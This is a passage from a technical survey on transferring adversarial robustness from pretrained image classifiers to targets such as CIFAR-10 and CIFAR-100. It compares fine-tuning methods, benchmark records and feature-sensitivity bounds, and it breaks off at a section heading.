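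The linear probing row supports both views. A feature extractor trained only on ImageNet, with a new final layer, beat a network trained from scratch on attacked CIFAR images by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10, which is close to sampling error, and by 1.8 on CIFAR-100. Hendrycks and colleagues read this as further proof that robust features transfer between datasets. But letting the feature extractor learn from attacked target images added another 10.8 and 7.4 points, so most of the improvement over training from scratch came from that step.

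Zhao and Bagchi found an even larger difference with a newer kind of network. They took a Swin transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, with weights from adversarial training on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, adversarial linear probing gave 35.19% robust accuracy and full adversarial fine-tuning gave 60.08%. On CIFAR-100 the scores were 24.75% and 36.17%. (These are results under ten steps of PGD at 8/255, taken at the best point in each training run, so they are somewhat flattering.)

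Neither experiment isolates the effect of attacking the target images, because neither includes the same source model fine-tuned on clean ones. Comparing the 46.6% above with Shafahi and colleagues' result on CIFAR-10 doesn't isolate it either. Their model, with a final layer trained on clean images, scored only 22.66% despite a smaller perturbation budget of 5/255, but the two source models also differ in architecture, image size and the budget used in training. Any of these could account for part of the difference.

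### Why ImageNet pictures might help on CIFAR

In 2018, Kaiming He and colleagues showed that pretraining on ImageNet often only speeds up training, and that a network trained from scratch for long enough reaches the same accuracy. The clean scores above are consistent with this. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that robustness is different because a shortage of data limits adversarial training much more than standard training.

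Their evidence is the gap between perfect robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 training images and 45.8% on test images. The network is evidently large enough, since it correctly classifies every attacked training image, but what it has learned is too specific to those images. The gap in clean accuracy is much smaller.

Training on more images makes memorising harder, even if the images don't show the target classes. To resist attacks on ImageNet's 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, a network has to find patterns of shape and texture that stay stable across many kinds of objects, and many of these patterns also occur in CIFAR images. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that closing the gap would take far more images from the target task itself. The ImageNet result suggests that other images can partly replace them, and removing the ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 lowered a smaller network's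 score by only about one point.

Part of the gain can be explained more simply, by short fine-tuning and an old baseline. Five epochs at a low learning rate give a network little time to memorise the target images, whereas the usual training from scratch gives it plenty. The CIFAR-10 baseline came from scores that Mądry and colleagues had published in 2017, and better ways of training on CIFAR-10 alone were just appearing when the comparison was made.

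Later measurements suggest that the baseline was weak. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) lists AutoAttack scores for many published models at the same budget of 8/255. The transferred CIFAR-10 network scores 54.92%. TRADES, a method presented at the same 2019 conference, scores 53.08% without an ImageNet source, and a 2020 model from a paper on overfitting in adversarial training scores 53.42%, also without extra data. Both of these networks are somewhat larger than the transferred one, but its lead over them is less than two points, far smaller than 11.6. On CIFAR-100, the lead had disappeared by 2020, when a network trained without extra images scored 28.86%, compared with 28.42% for the transferred one.

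Using ImageNet as the source dataset did help, and the result set a record at the time. The original comparison probably exaggerates the gain, which depends on how well the competing model was trained.

### When target images are scarce

Shafahi and colleagues accept that adversarial fine-tuning produces more robust models on the full CIFAR datasets, but they argue that it loses this advantage when training images are scarce, which is when transfer is most useful. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and people usually turn to transfer learning because they have far fewer.

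To test this, they cut CIFAR-100 down to subsets with a varying number of training images per class and compared three methods:

- adversarial training on the subset from scratch;
- adversarial fine-tuning from a robust ImageNet model, in the manner of Hendrycks and colleagues;
- a new final layer on the same robust ImageNet model, trained on clean images only.

They scored each method on clean accuracy, robust accuracy under PGD-20 at 5/255, and the average of the two. With very few images per class, the clean final layer scored highest on all three measures. With more images, but still fewer than the full 500 per class, adversarial fine-tuning overtook it in robust accuracy, though the clean final layer stayed ahead in clean accuracy. Training from scratch did worse than adversarial fine-tuning on both clean and adversarial images, which supports Hendrycks and colleagues on the value of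 a robust source.

The pattern on CIFAR-10 was similar, except that with enough images adversarial fine-tuning also had the higher average score. When all the target images are available, adversarial training from scratch also has a higher average than clean linear probing. Based on the scores in the previous section, it averages 67.6% on CIFAR-10 and 44.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 55.5% and 42.0% for clean linear probing.

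The clean method is plausibly better when the target dataset has few images, because of the same overfitting that motivated using ImageNet as the source. A network that memorises 50,000 attacked images will memorise a few thousand even more easily. A frozen extractor keeps what it learned from ImageNet, and the final layer is easier to fit to clean images.

Shafahi and colleagues describe training the last layer for 50 epochs, but it is unclear whether the adversarial training they compare against also updated the earlier layers. If it did not, the experiment compares two ways of training a final layer, and full adversarial fine-tuning might do better than their results suggest when images are plentiful and worse when images are scarce.

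Zhao and Bagchi's results show that updating the extractor can reduce robustness. On Stanford Dogs, which has about 100 training images for each of 120 breeds, their Swin transformer reached 34.15% robust accuracy with adversarial linear probing and 24.48% with full adversarial fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning did better by a wide margin. The small number of images may not fully explain the Stanford Dogs result, because dogs are also well represented in ImageNet. Both methods trained on attacked images, so the result supports freezing the features but is not evidence against attacking the target images.

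### The cost of attacking every image

Shafahi and colleagues also replied that training the final layer on clean images takes less time. It took a third as long as their adversarial fine-tuning, which used three PGD steps, because training time grows roughly with the number of steps.

The ratio can be much worse. The table gives the hours Zhao and Bagchi took to fine-tune a Swin transformer for 40 epochs on Caltech256, a collection of images of everyday objects, using one A100 graphics processor.

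| Layers updated | Clean images | FGSM images | PGD images, seven steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | 0.7 | 2.3 | 12.0 |
| Whole network | 2.3 | 3.8 | 13.5 |

With seven-step PGD, training only the final layer takes nearly 17 times as long on attacked images as on clean ones. Freezing the extractor saves little because most of the time goes into making the attacked images rather than updating the weights. Each attack step still requires a forward and backward pass through the whole network.

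The middle column shows Zhao and Bagchi's remedy, training with the one-step FGSM attack. Networks trained this way can end up with no resistance to PGD, a known problem called catastrophic overfitting. Zhao and Bagchi saw this in a ResNet-50 trained from scratch at 8/255. When they started from a robust ImageNet model, it did not happen at 4/255 or 8/255, even with full fine-tuning. With linear probing, training stayed stable up to 32/255, far beyond any budget in normal use. They suggest that limiting how far the features can change prevents catastrophic overfitting.

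On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning of the Swin transformer with FGSM gave 57.60% robust accuracy, 2.5 points less than with PGD. On CIFAR-100 it gave 35.74%, less than half a point below PGD. Across five target datasets, FGSM training lost an average of 1.39 points relative to PGD at 8/255 and 0.39 at 4/255, but took about a quarter of the time. Zhao and Bagchi also ran AutoAttack on models for two of the other datasets and found an average difference of at most half a point between FGSM and PGD training, so a weak test is unlikely to explain the robustness from FGSM.

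This weakens the objection about training time a good deal. Fine-tuning the whole network on FGSM images takes 1.7 times as long as on clean images. Training only the final layer on clean images is still the fastest option, at less than a fifth of that time. But most users can spare the extra hours, and on a dataset like CIFAR-10 they gain a large amount of robustness. This is also a good argument for the second view as a whole, since the robust source makes a fast form of adversarial training safe to use.

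### Current records and how they were set

The 2019 scores are far below today's best. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), has 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.68% clean accuracy. The top CIFAR-100 model, from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), has 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% clean accuracy.

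*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives slightly different records, naming MeanSparse models as the most robust, with 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 44.78% on CIFAR-100 under plain AutoAttack. MeanSparse adds an operation to a network that has already had adversarial training. An attack that works around this operation lowers the scores to 73.10% and 42.25%, below the scores of the networks without it. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest score any attack has achieved, which is the safer figure.

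Both leading models learned from synthetic images that a diffusion model (a kind of image generator) produced in the style of the target dataset, and neither was pretrained on ImageNet. For the leading CIFAR-10 model, Bartoldson and colleagues generated 300 million images, 6,000 times as many as in the real training set. They then ran adversarial training with ten PGD steps per image. They used the TRADES loss, which penalises wrong answers on clean images and any difference between the model's outputs on the clean and attacked versions. The network is a Wide ResNet with 94 layers, and its final weights are an average over the course of training.

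Synthetic images, like an ImageNet source, address the shortage of training images. A network that trains on hundreds of millions of different images is unlikely to memorise them. Unlike ImageNet images, synthetic images also show the target classes, with the target dataset's image size and labels.

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much this likeness matters. They trained Wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million images from generators of varying quality, and fitted the loss under attack with

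$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B_F}{D^{\beta}} + E_F .$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and $F$ is a standard measure of how far the generated images are from real ones. $A$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants, while $B_F$ and $E_F$ depend on $F$. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither affects the third. The third term grows as the generated images become less like real ones, so adding more of them cannot fully compensate.

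This may help explain why synthetic images became more useful than ImageNet for improving robustness on CIFAR. Photographs from another dataset, however numerous, match the target less closely than images from a good generator. But the formula describes images with CIFAR-10 labels, and nobody fitted it to a source model trained on other classes, so the parallel is only suggestive.

The next table compares the two approaches by the lowest robust accuracy that Croce and colleagues list for each model. All attacks had a budget of 8/255.

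| Network and year | Images beyond the CIFAR training set | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, 2019 | Downsampled ImageNet, for the source model | 54.92 | 28.42 |
| XCiT-L12, 2022 | ImageNet, probably for the source model | 57.58 | 35.08 |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2020 | None | 57.14 | 30.03 |
| WideResNet-28-10, 2023 | Synthetic | 67.31 | 38.77 |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2023 | Synthetic | 70.69 | 42.66 |
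| WideResNet-94-16, 2024 | Synthetic | 73.71 | – |

The first row is the network of Hendrycks and colleagues, which now ranks 32nd of 38 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 version of XCiT, a vision transformer, is very likely a transfer too, because the leaderboard marks it as using extra data and also lists a robust ImageNet version of the same network.

On these figures, transfer from ImageNet no longer beats the best training without it. The best ImageNet transfer in the table is 16 points behind the leader on CIFAR-10 and between 7 and 8 behind on CIFAR-100. Larger networks explain only part of this gap. The models in the first and fourth rows have the same architecture, and the one trained with synthetic images is ahead by about 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 on CIFAR-100. Training recipes also improved between 2019 and 2023, so the images don't explain all of that lead. They probably explain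 most of it, since adding extra images to the training of a WideResNet-70-16 in a 2020 study improved its results by 8.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.9 on CIFAR-100.

Newer transfers still score lower than adversarial training on the target dataset. Zhao and Bagchi's best scores with the Swin transformer were 60.08% on CIFAR-10 and 36.90% on CIFAR-100, where they trained small modules added to the network. The WideResNet-28-10 trained with synthetic images scored higher on both datasets, even though it is a smaller network and was tested more strictly.

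Clean accuracy is also no longer a reason to avoid adversarial training on CIFAR itself. The current leading robust models reach 93.68% on CIFAR-10 and 75.22% on CIFAR-100, well above the 88.33% and 68.88% that Shafahi and colleagues got by training only a final layer on clean images. They are still less accurate than the best ordinary models, for which Bunzel gives clean accuracies of 99.50% and 96.08%. A final layer trained on clean images would no doubt also do better on a modern robust source model than it did in 2019.

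These records have stood for some time, and in July 2026 Bunzel found no model on RobustBench from later than 2024. But research has continued along the same lines. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses between 1 million and 50 million synthetic images for CIFAR-10 and 1 million for CIFAR-100. For ImageNet, its networks start from strong pretrained models and also train on 4 million synthetic images, so the two approaches can be combined. The published CIFAR records don't show what a robust ImageNet source would add to training on synthetic images.

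The comparison also leaves out compute, where transfer has its clearest remaining advantage. Training the CIFAR-10 leader took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Zhao and Bagchi's fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 with PGD took about 13 hours on one A100, which could perform at most about $1.5\times10^{19}$ operations in that time, or 1.5% as many. This excludes training the source model, but anyone can download one. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that scaling current methods to match human performance on attacked CIFAR-10 images, which they put at about 90%, would take around $10^{30}$ operations. People don't reach 100% because some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits.

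Synthetic images also depend on a generator trained on the target dataset. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but a generator trained on only a few images per class would probably produce little variety. For datasets that small, a robust ImageNet model remains the more practical source of extra data.

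## The case that stability on the target images decides the outcome

The argument for reusing robust features assumes that no attack can move an image's features very far. Adversarial training makes this true of source images, but perhaps not of target images. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, measured how far attacks move the features of target images and proved two limits on the harm an attack can do given that distance. On this third view, a new final layer is enough if the features are stable on the target images; otherwise, the feature extractor may have to change.

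### The adversarial sensitivity score

Nern and colleagues write a model as $f(x)=Wg(x)$. Here $g$ is the feature extractor (called $h$ in the earlier inequality), and $W$ holds the final layer's weights, with one row $W_i$ for each label. Multiplying row $W_i$ by the features gives the logit of label $i$, which is the model's raw score for that label. For a set of $n$ images, the adversarial sensitivity score is

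$$\mathrm{AS}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2 .$$

For each image, the attacker looks for the change within the budget that moves the features the greatest Euclidean distance. The score is the average of these distances, so a low score means stable features. In practice, one runs PGD to maximize the distance between clean and attacked features instead of the classification loss. This requires no labels or final layer, so a user can compute the score on target images before any transfer.

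The score depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying every feature by ten and dividing every weight in $W$ by ten leaves the model's answers unchanged but makes the score ten times larger. Comparing one extractor's scores on the target and the source is therefore safer than comparing the scores of two extractors.

### A limit on the rise in loss

The first theorem limits how much an attack can raise the average loss. It needs a loss that is Lipschitz, meaning that the loss never changes by more than a constant $C$ times the change in the logits. For cross-entropy, $C=2$ if one measures the change in the logits by the largest change in any one of them. To see why, write the loss for logits $z$ and true label $y$ as

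$$\ell(z,y)=\log\sum_j e^{z_j}-z_y ,$$

and suppose that no logit moves by more than $t$. The second term then moves by at most $t$. Each exponential in the sum grows or shrinks by a factor of at most $e^t$, so the logarithm also moves by at most $t$, which makes $2t$ in total.

Now take one image $x$, let $\delta^*$ be the change within the budget that raises its loss the most, and let $\Delta=g(x+\delta^*)-g(x)$ be the resulting shift in its features. The bound follows in four steps:

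1. The logit of label $i$ changes by the dot product $W_i\cdot\Delta$.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so $|W_i\cdot\Delta|\le\|W_i\|_2\|\Delta\|_2$. If $L(W)$ is the length of the longest row of $W$, no logit moves by more than $L(W)\|\Delta\|_2$.
3. Because the loss is Lipschitz, it rises by at most $C\,L(W)\,\|\Delta\|_2$.
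4. The attacker chose $\delta^*$ to raise the loss, and some other change may move the features further. Replacing $\|\Delta\|_2$ with the largest possible shift can therefore only make the limit larger.

Averaging over the $n$ images gives the finite-sample version of the theorem:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f(x_i+\delta),y_i\big)-\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)\Big]\;\le\; C\,L(W)\,\mathrm{AS}.$$

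The full theorem covers all images from the same distribution, including ones that nobody has tested. If the loss always lies between 0 and $C_2$, then with probability at least $1-\rho$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}-\mathcal L\;\le\; C\,L(W)\,\mathrm{AS}+C_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}} ,$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ and $\mathcal L$ are the expected losses with and without an attack. The last term allows for an unrepresentative sample and comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value. With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, it equals about 1.4% of $C_2$. The model must be fixed before one draws the images, so they can't be images it trained on.

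### A condition under which the label cannot change

A limit on the average loss doesn't determine how many labels an attack can change. The second theorem deals with labels directly, one image at a time, and is a rearranged form of the inequality behind the case for reusing robust features. Suppose the model gives image $x$ the label $y$. The label cannot change if every attack within the budget moves the features by less than

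$$r(x)=\min_{i\neq y}\;\frac{z_y-z_i}{\|W_y-W_i\|_2} ,$$

where $z_i=W_i\cdot g(x)$ is the logit of label $i$. For each other label, one divides the logit gap by the distance between the two weight rows, and $r(x)$ is the smallest result.

For the proof, take any other label $i$ and any change $\delta$ within the budget, and let $z'$ be the logits after the attack. The new gap is

$$z'_y-z'_i=(z_y-z_i)+(W_y-W_i)\cdot\big[g(x+\delta)-g(x)\big].$$

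By Cauchy–Schwarz, the last term can lower the gap by at most the distance between the two rows times the size of the feature shift. If the shift is smaller than $r(x)$, this product is smaller than the original gap, so $y$ still scores higher than every other label $i$.

The quantity $r(x)$ is the distance, in feature space, from the image to the nearest boundary where the label would change. The theorem compares this distance with the furthest an attack can push the features. If the distance is greater, the attack cannot change the model's label, whether that label is right or wrong.

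To illustrate the criterion with invented numbers, suppose an extractor computes two features and the final layer has the rows (4, 0) for "cat", (0, 3) for "dog" and (0, −3) for "truck". The distance from the cat row to each of the other rows is 5.

| Image | Features | Logits: cat, dog, truck | Distance to nearest boundary | Largest feature shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0.5) | 8, 1.5, −1.5 | 6.5 / 5 = 1.3 | 1.0 | Stays "cat" |
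| B | (1, 0.5) | 4, 1.5, −1.5 | 2.5 / 5 = 0.5 | 0.8 | Undecided |

The criterion leaves image B undecided because the outcome depends on the direction of the shift. If an attack can move the features by 0.8 straight towards the dog boundary, they become (0.36, 0.98). The cat logit falls to 1.44 and the dog logit rises to 2.94, so the label changes. But if changes to the pixels can move the features only parallel to that boundary, between (1.48, 1.14) and (0.52, −0.14), the cat logit stays at least 1.66 above both other logits. No attack then changes the label, even though the image fails the criterion.

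The loss bound is loose for the same numbers. The sensitivity score of the two images is 0.9 and the longest row has length 4, so the bound on the rise in average loss is 2 × 4 × 0.9 = 7.2. The actual rise would be only about 0.9, even if attacks could push the features in any direction.

### Tests on CIFAR-10 and other targets

Nern and colleagues took two adversarially trained Wide ResNets from RobustBench, one trained on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. They trained new final layers on clean images from CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scene). They then ran the PGD-20 attack twice, once to raise the loss and once to move the features. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 model and 1/255 for the ImageNet model, whose input images they enlarged to 256×256.

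| Source and budget | Images | Sensitivity score | Clean loss | Attacked loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 2.71 | 3.27 | – | – |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 1.55 | 70.9 | 42.2 |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 0.45 | 1.25 | 84 | 56.2 |
| | Intel Image | 1.05 | 0.61 | 1.08 | 78.5 | 56.8 |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | ImageNet | 1.27 | 1.38 | 1.64 | – | – |
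| | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 0.22 | 4.36 | 92 | 16 |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 0.36 | 9.76 | 87 | 0 |
| | Intel Image | 2.75 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 91.2 | 85.3 |

The CIFAR-100 source model's features were as stable on CIFAR-10 as on CIFAR-100, and the model kept about 60% of its correct answers under attack. The ImageNet source model's features moved twelve times as far on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and that model kept about 17% of its correct answers, although the attack against it had an eighth of the budget.

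The ImageNet rows are the best evidence for the third view, because they separate stability from clean accuracy. Hua and colleagues had found that clean accuracy after linear probing was associated with robustness after transfer. Here the ImageNet source had similar clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and Intel Image, at 92% and 91.2%, but its robust accuracy was 16% on CIFAR-10 and 85.3% on Intel Image. The sensitivity scores also differed widely, at 15.7 for CIFAR-10 and 2.75 for Intel Image, and a user could have computed them without labels.

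The robust accuracies for the CIFAR-100 source are probably too high. When Nern and colleagues trained a new final layer for that source on CIFAR-100 itself, they measured 46.8% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. The source comes from RobustBench, where the leading CIFAR-100 model has only 42.66% at that budget. Their attack may partly explain the difference, because it took steps of 0.7 times the budget, or 5.6/255, where Mądry and colleagues had used 2/255. Nern and colleagues chose the larger step because it gave the highest sensitivity scores, but it may not be the best for changing labels.

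Results also vary between transfers from ImageNet to CIFAR-10. Shafahi and colleagues had measured 22.66%, compared with the 16%, at a budget five times as large, but their source model, image size and final layer all differed.

Nern and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, in which only the training of the extractor varied. They trained a small network to predict the orientation of simple shapes in grey images, then gave it new final layers that predicted the shapes' size, orientation or position. Under PGD with a budget of 16/255, the sensitivity score was 2.29 after adversarial training, 23.80 after ordinary training and 29.25 with no training. The rise in prediction error, divided by the size of the final layer's weights, was 0.02 to 0.10 for the adversarially trained extractor and 1.20 to 3.32 for the ordinarily trained one.

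In the main tests, every image that met the label criterion withstood the attack, but many others withstood it without meeting the criterion. With the CIFAR-100 source, 13.4% of CIFAR-10 images met the criterion (an appendix gives 11.3%), while 42.2% withstood the attack. With the ImageNet source, 0.1% of CIFAR-10 images met it and 16% withstood the attack. The criterion performed best on Intel Image with the ImageNet source, where 56.2% of images met it and 85.3% withstood the attack.

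Images that meet the criterion may also withstand stronger attacks, since they are further from the boundary than they need to be. Nern and colleagues doubled the attack budget to 16/255 for the CIFAR-100 source, and 18.4% of CIFAR-10 images were still classified correctly, more than had met the criterion at 8/255. This fits the idea, but the two totals don't show that the same images are in both groups.

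### The size of the final layer's weights

The loss bound depends on both the sensitivity score and the length of the final layer's longest weight row, which suggests that smaller weights could limit the rise in loss under attack. To test this, Nern and colleagues retrained the final layers with a penalty on large weights. For the CIFAR-100 source on CIFAR-10, the length of the longest row fell from 4.4 to 2.1, and the rise in loss fell from 0.74 to 0.46. For the ImageNet source, the length fell from 1.9 to 1.4, and the rise in loss fell from 4.14 to 3.57. The sensitivity scores stayed the same because the extractors were frozen.

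They conclude that penalising the weights improves the transfer of robustness, but a smaller rise in loss is weak evidence for that. Halving every weight halves every logit, which can shrink the rise in loss without changing the predicted label of any clean or attacked image. Rescaling doesn't affect the label criterion, because it changes the logit gap and the distance between the weight rows by the same factor. The penalty may also have turned the rows in better directions, which could make the labels more robust, but the smaller rise in loss could come from either this or rescaling.

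The weights can also be used to correct for the scale of the features. Multiplying the sensitivity score by the length of the longest row gives a number that doesn't depend on that scale. For the six transfers in the table, this product runs from 3.3 to 106. Ranking the transfers by the product matches their order by how much the attack raised their loss, except that one neighbouring pair is swapped. Ranking by the sensitivity score alone puts four pairs in the wrong order. Six transfers are too few to prove much. Computing the product also requires training the final layer first, but linear probing on clean images takes little compute.

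### How well the score predicts robustness

The theorems are true, but they leave a lot of room. For the CIFAR-100 source on CIFAR-10, the bound allows the loss to rise by 8.6, and it actually rose by 0.74. Over the six transfers, the bound was between 12 and 55 times the actual rise. There are several reasons for this:

- The constant 2 for cross-entropy applies when the model gives the true label almost no probability. For small changes the constant is $2(1-p_y)$, where $p_y$ is that probability, so a model that is 90% sure of the right answer has a constant of 0.2.
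- Cauchy–Schwarz gives the exact change in a logit only if the features move along the same line as the weight row. Most shifts in a space of hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles to any given row.
- The attack that moves the features furthest is usually not the one that does the most damage.

The bounds guarantee that robustness survives if the score is low enough, but a high score doesn't prove that the model is fragile. The case for using the score to predict robustness therefore rests on the measurements, which are clearest when the differences are large. With the CIFAR-100 source, Fashion-MNIST had twice the score of CIFAR-10, yet the model kept a larger share of its correct answers on Fashion-MNIST (67% against 60%). Two measurements of the same extractor on CIFAR-100 also gave scores of 1.0 and 0.835, so a difference of that size means little.

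One result is harder to reconcile with the score. When Nern and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 128×128 instead of 256×256 for the ImageNet source, robust accuracy rose from 16% to 57%, but the score fell only from 15.7 to 12.7. Features can evidently move a long way in directions that hardly affect the labels, as in the second outcome for image B above, and the score counts this movement the same as any other.

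#### Why a measured shift is not a guarantee

The label criterion depends on the largest shift that any attack could cause, but PGD gives only a lower bound on that shift. An image that seems to meet the criterion may therefore not meet it. The 100% success rate in the tests is reassuring, but the tests used PGD both to estimate the shift and to attack the labels.

The error can be large. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, added their own defence to CLIP, an image encoder trained on captioned pictures, and then attacked its features. They counted an image as protected if the cosine similarity between its clean and attacked features stayed above 0.5, where 1 means the features point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. With a fairly large attack budget, 79.8% of images seemed protected under PGD, but only 5.4% were protected under a version of PGD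 that adjusts its own step size, like the one in AutoAttack.

Their defence provides a real guarantee. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages the resulting features, because an average over noise can't change abruptly when the image changes a little. Let $\hat S$ be the average of $(1+\cos)/2$, where $\cos$ is the similarity between the features of the noisy and the clean image. Then no attack that moves the image by a total distance of at most $\varepsilon$ can push the similarity between the averaged features and the clean ones below

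$$2\,\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\hat S)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Big)-1 ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\hat S=0.95$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, for example, the similarity stays above about 0.75.

Xia and colleagues then turn this into a guarantee about the predicted label, using a rule much like that of Nern and colleagues. When the features and the weight rows all have length 1, the label stays the same as long as the similarity exceeds $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $r$ is again the distance to the nearest boundary. A similarity of 0.75 therefore guarantees that the label stays the same for images with $r$ above about 0.66.

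The guarantee covers only small attacks. With the strongest noise Xia and colleagues used, CLIP's features were guaranteed to keep a similarity of at least 0.5 up to an average distance of 0.455. An attacker who changes every value in a 224×224 colour image by 8/255 moves the image a distance of about 12, if values run from 0 to 1. The guarantee also applies only to the averaged features, and they ran the encoder on 10,000 noisy copies of each image to compute it. A PGD score takes much less computation, but it is only an estimate.

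#### What the score cannot forecast

Full fine-tuning changes the extractor, so a score computed before transfer no longer describes it. Nern and colleagues found that this earlier score didn't predict robustness after full fine-tuning. Both theorems still hold for the fine-tuned model, but only with a score computed after fine-tuning. In some cases with a high initial score, full fine-tuning kept more robustness than linear probing, so the initial score may still help a user decide when not to freeze the extractor.

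Other studies of linear probing support the general idea. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) finds a roughly linear relation between how far perturbations spread a model's features and how accurate a linear layer is on the perturbed images. The relation is close enough to predict that accuracy from the features. However, these are common perturbations, not ones chosen to fool the model.

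*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) uses attacks to compare ResNets trained on ImageNet in different ways, with and without labels. It finds that the models most vulnerable on ImageNet also tend to be the most vulnerable after linear probing on a new dataset. This pattern helps a user choose among source models, but it doesn't show how much robustness each one keeps, since the order would be the same if every model lost half its robustness.

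### Later theory on why stability might carry over

The two theorems take the sensitivity score as given and don't explain when it will be low on new images. Since low scores are useful, one answer is to train for them directly. *Robust CLIP* (2024) describes such a method, which fine-tunes an encoder $\phi$ so that its features for attacked images stay close to the original encoder's features for the clean ones. The loss for an image is

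$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2 ,$$

and PGD finds the maximum. If this loss is $\ell$, then both the clean and the attacked features lie within $\sqrt{\ell}$ of the same point, so no attack can move them by more than $2\sqrt{\ell}$. Training with this loss therefore lowers the sensitivity score on the training images. Whether the score is also low on a different dataset remains a matter for measurement.

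Several newer theorems show robustness carrying over to new tasks, but each assumes some link between source and target. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) models an image as a combination of a few features from a large set. Its network has one hidden layer, whose units stay off unless their input is strong enough. In ordinary training, a unit can learn several features. When one of them is present and switches the unit on, an attacker can exploit the others through it. Adversarial training pushes nearly every unit to respond to a single feature, so units for absent features stay off and the attacker can't use them.

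Suppose there are 1,000 equally important features and ten are present. The harm from a small attack is proportional to $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ if each unit responds to one feature, but it can be proportional to $\sqrt{1000}\approx31.6$ if the units respond to mixtures. Xing and colleagues prove that a final layer trained on clean target images inherits the advantage of units that respond to one feature. Their proof assumes that the source and target images consist of the same underlying features, encoded in pixels in the same way, although the labels may differ.

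Their experiments also show that stable features don't fully determine robust accuracy. They took a ResNet-18 with 49.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255, replaced its final layer and froze the rest. Training the new layer on clean CIFAR-10 images gave 42.9%, and training it on attacked ones gave 48.4%. The features were equally stable in both cases because the extractor was frozen, yet robust accuracy differed by 5.5 points. Shafahi and colleagues saw no loss when they retrained a final layer on clean CIFAR-10 images, so the size of this effect seems to depend on the network or on how one trains the layer.

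A different kind of result concerns the number of images needed. Watkins, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning*, consider an extractor that learns from $t$ source tasks with $n$ attacked images each, followed by a final layer that learns from $m$ attacked target images. Their limit on how far the model's loss under attack exceeds the best possible shrinks in proportion to

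$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,C_F}{n}+\frac{d\,C_H}{nt}}+\sqrt{\frac{k\,C_F}{m}} ,$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of input values, $k$ is the number of features, and $C_H$ and $C_F$ measure the complexity of the extractor and the final layer. The extractor is by far the more complex part, and its term shrinks with all $nt$ source images. The target images only have to pay for the final layer and the smaller number $k$. This supports adversarial linear probing when target images are scarce.

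However, Watkins and colleagues assume that the images follow the same distribution in every task and only the labelling differs. This assumption excludes the problem that Nern and colleagues measured, where the ImageNet source became unstable on CIFAR-10 images because they look different from ImageNet images.

The work on in-context learning also relies on the tasks being alike. *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) gave the first theoretical argument that a simplified one-layer transformer could adapt robustly to new tasks from clean examples, by focusing on the robust features in each task. The result bounded the model's average margin, which doesn't determine its accuracy under attack. Kumano's 2026 theorem, described earlier, covers accuracy under attack for deeper networks.

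Kumano also tested six-layer transformers on real images, using two-class tasks built from classes the networks had not seen in training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy on the new tasks from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%, while clean accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 74.6%. Guessing gives 50% on clean images in a two-class task, so 52.8% is modest. The networks adapted without any attacked examples of the new classes, but these classes came from the same image collections as the old ones, so the features were much more likely to stay stable than in a move from ImageNet to CIFAR.

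## What full fine-tuning on clean images does to robustness

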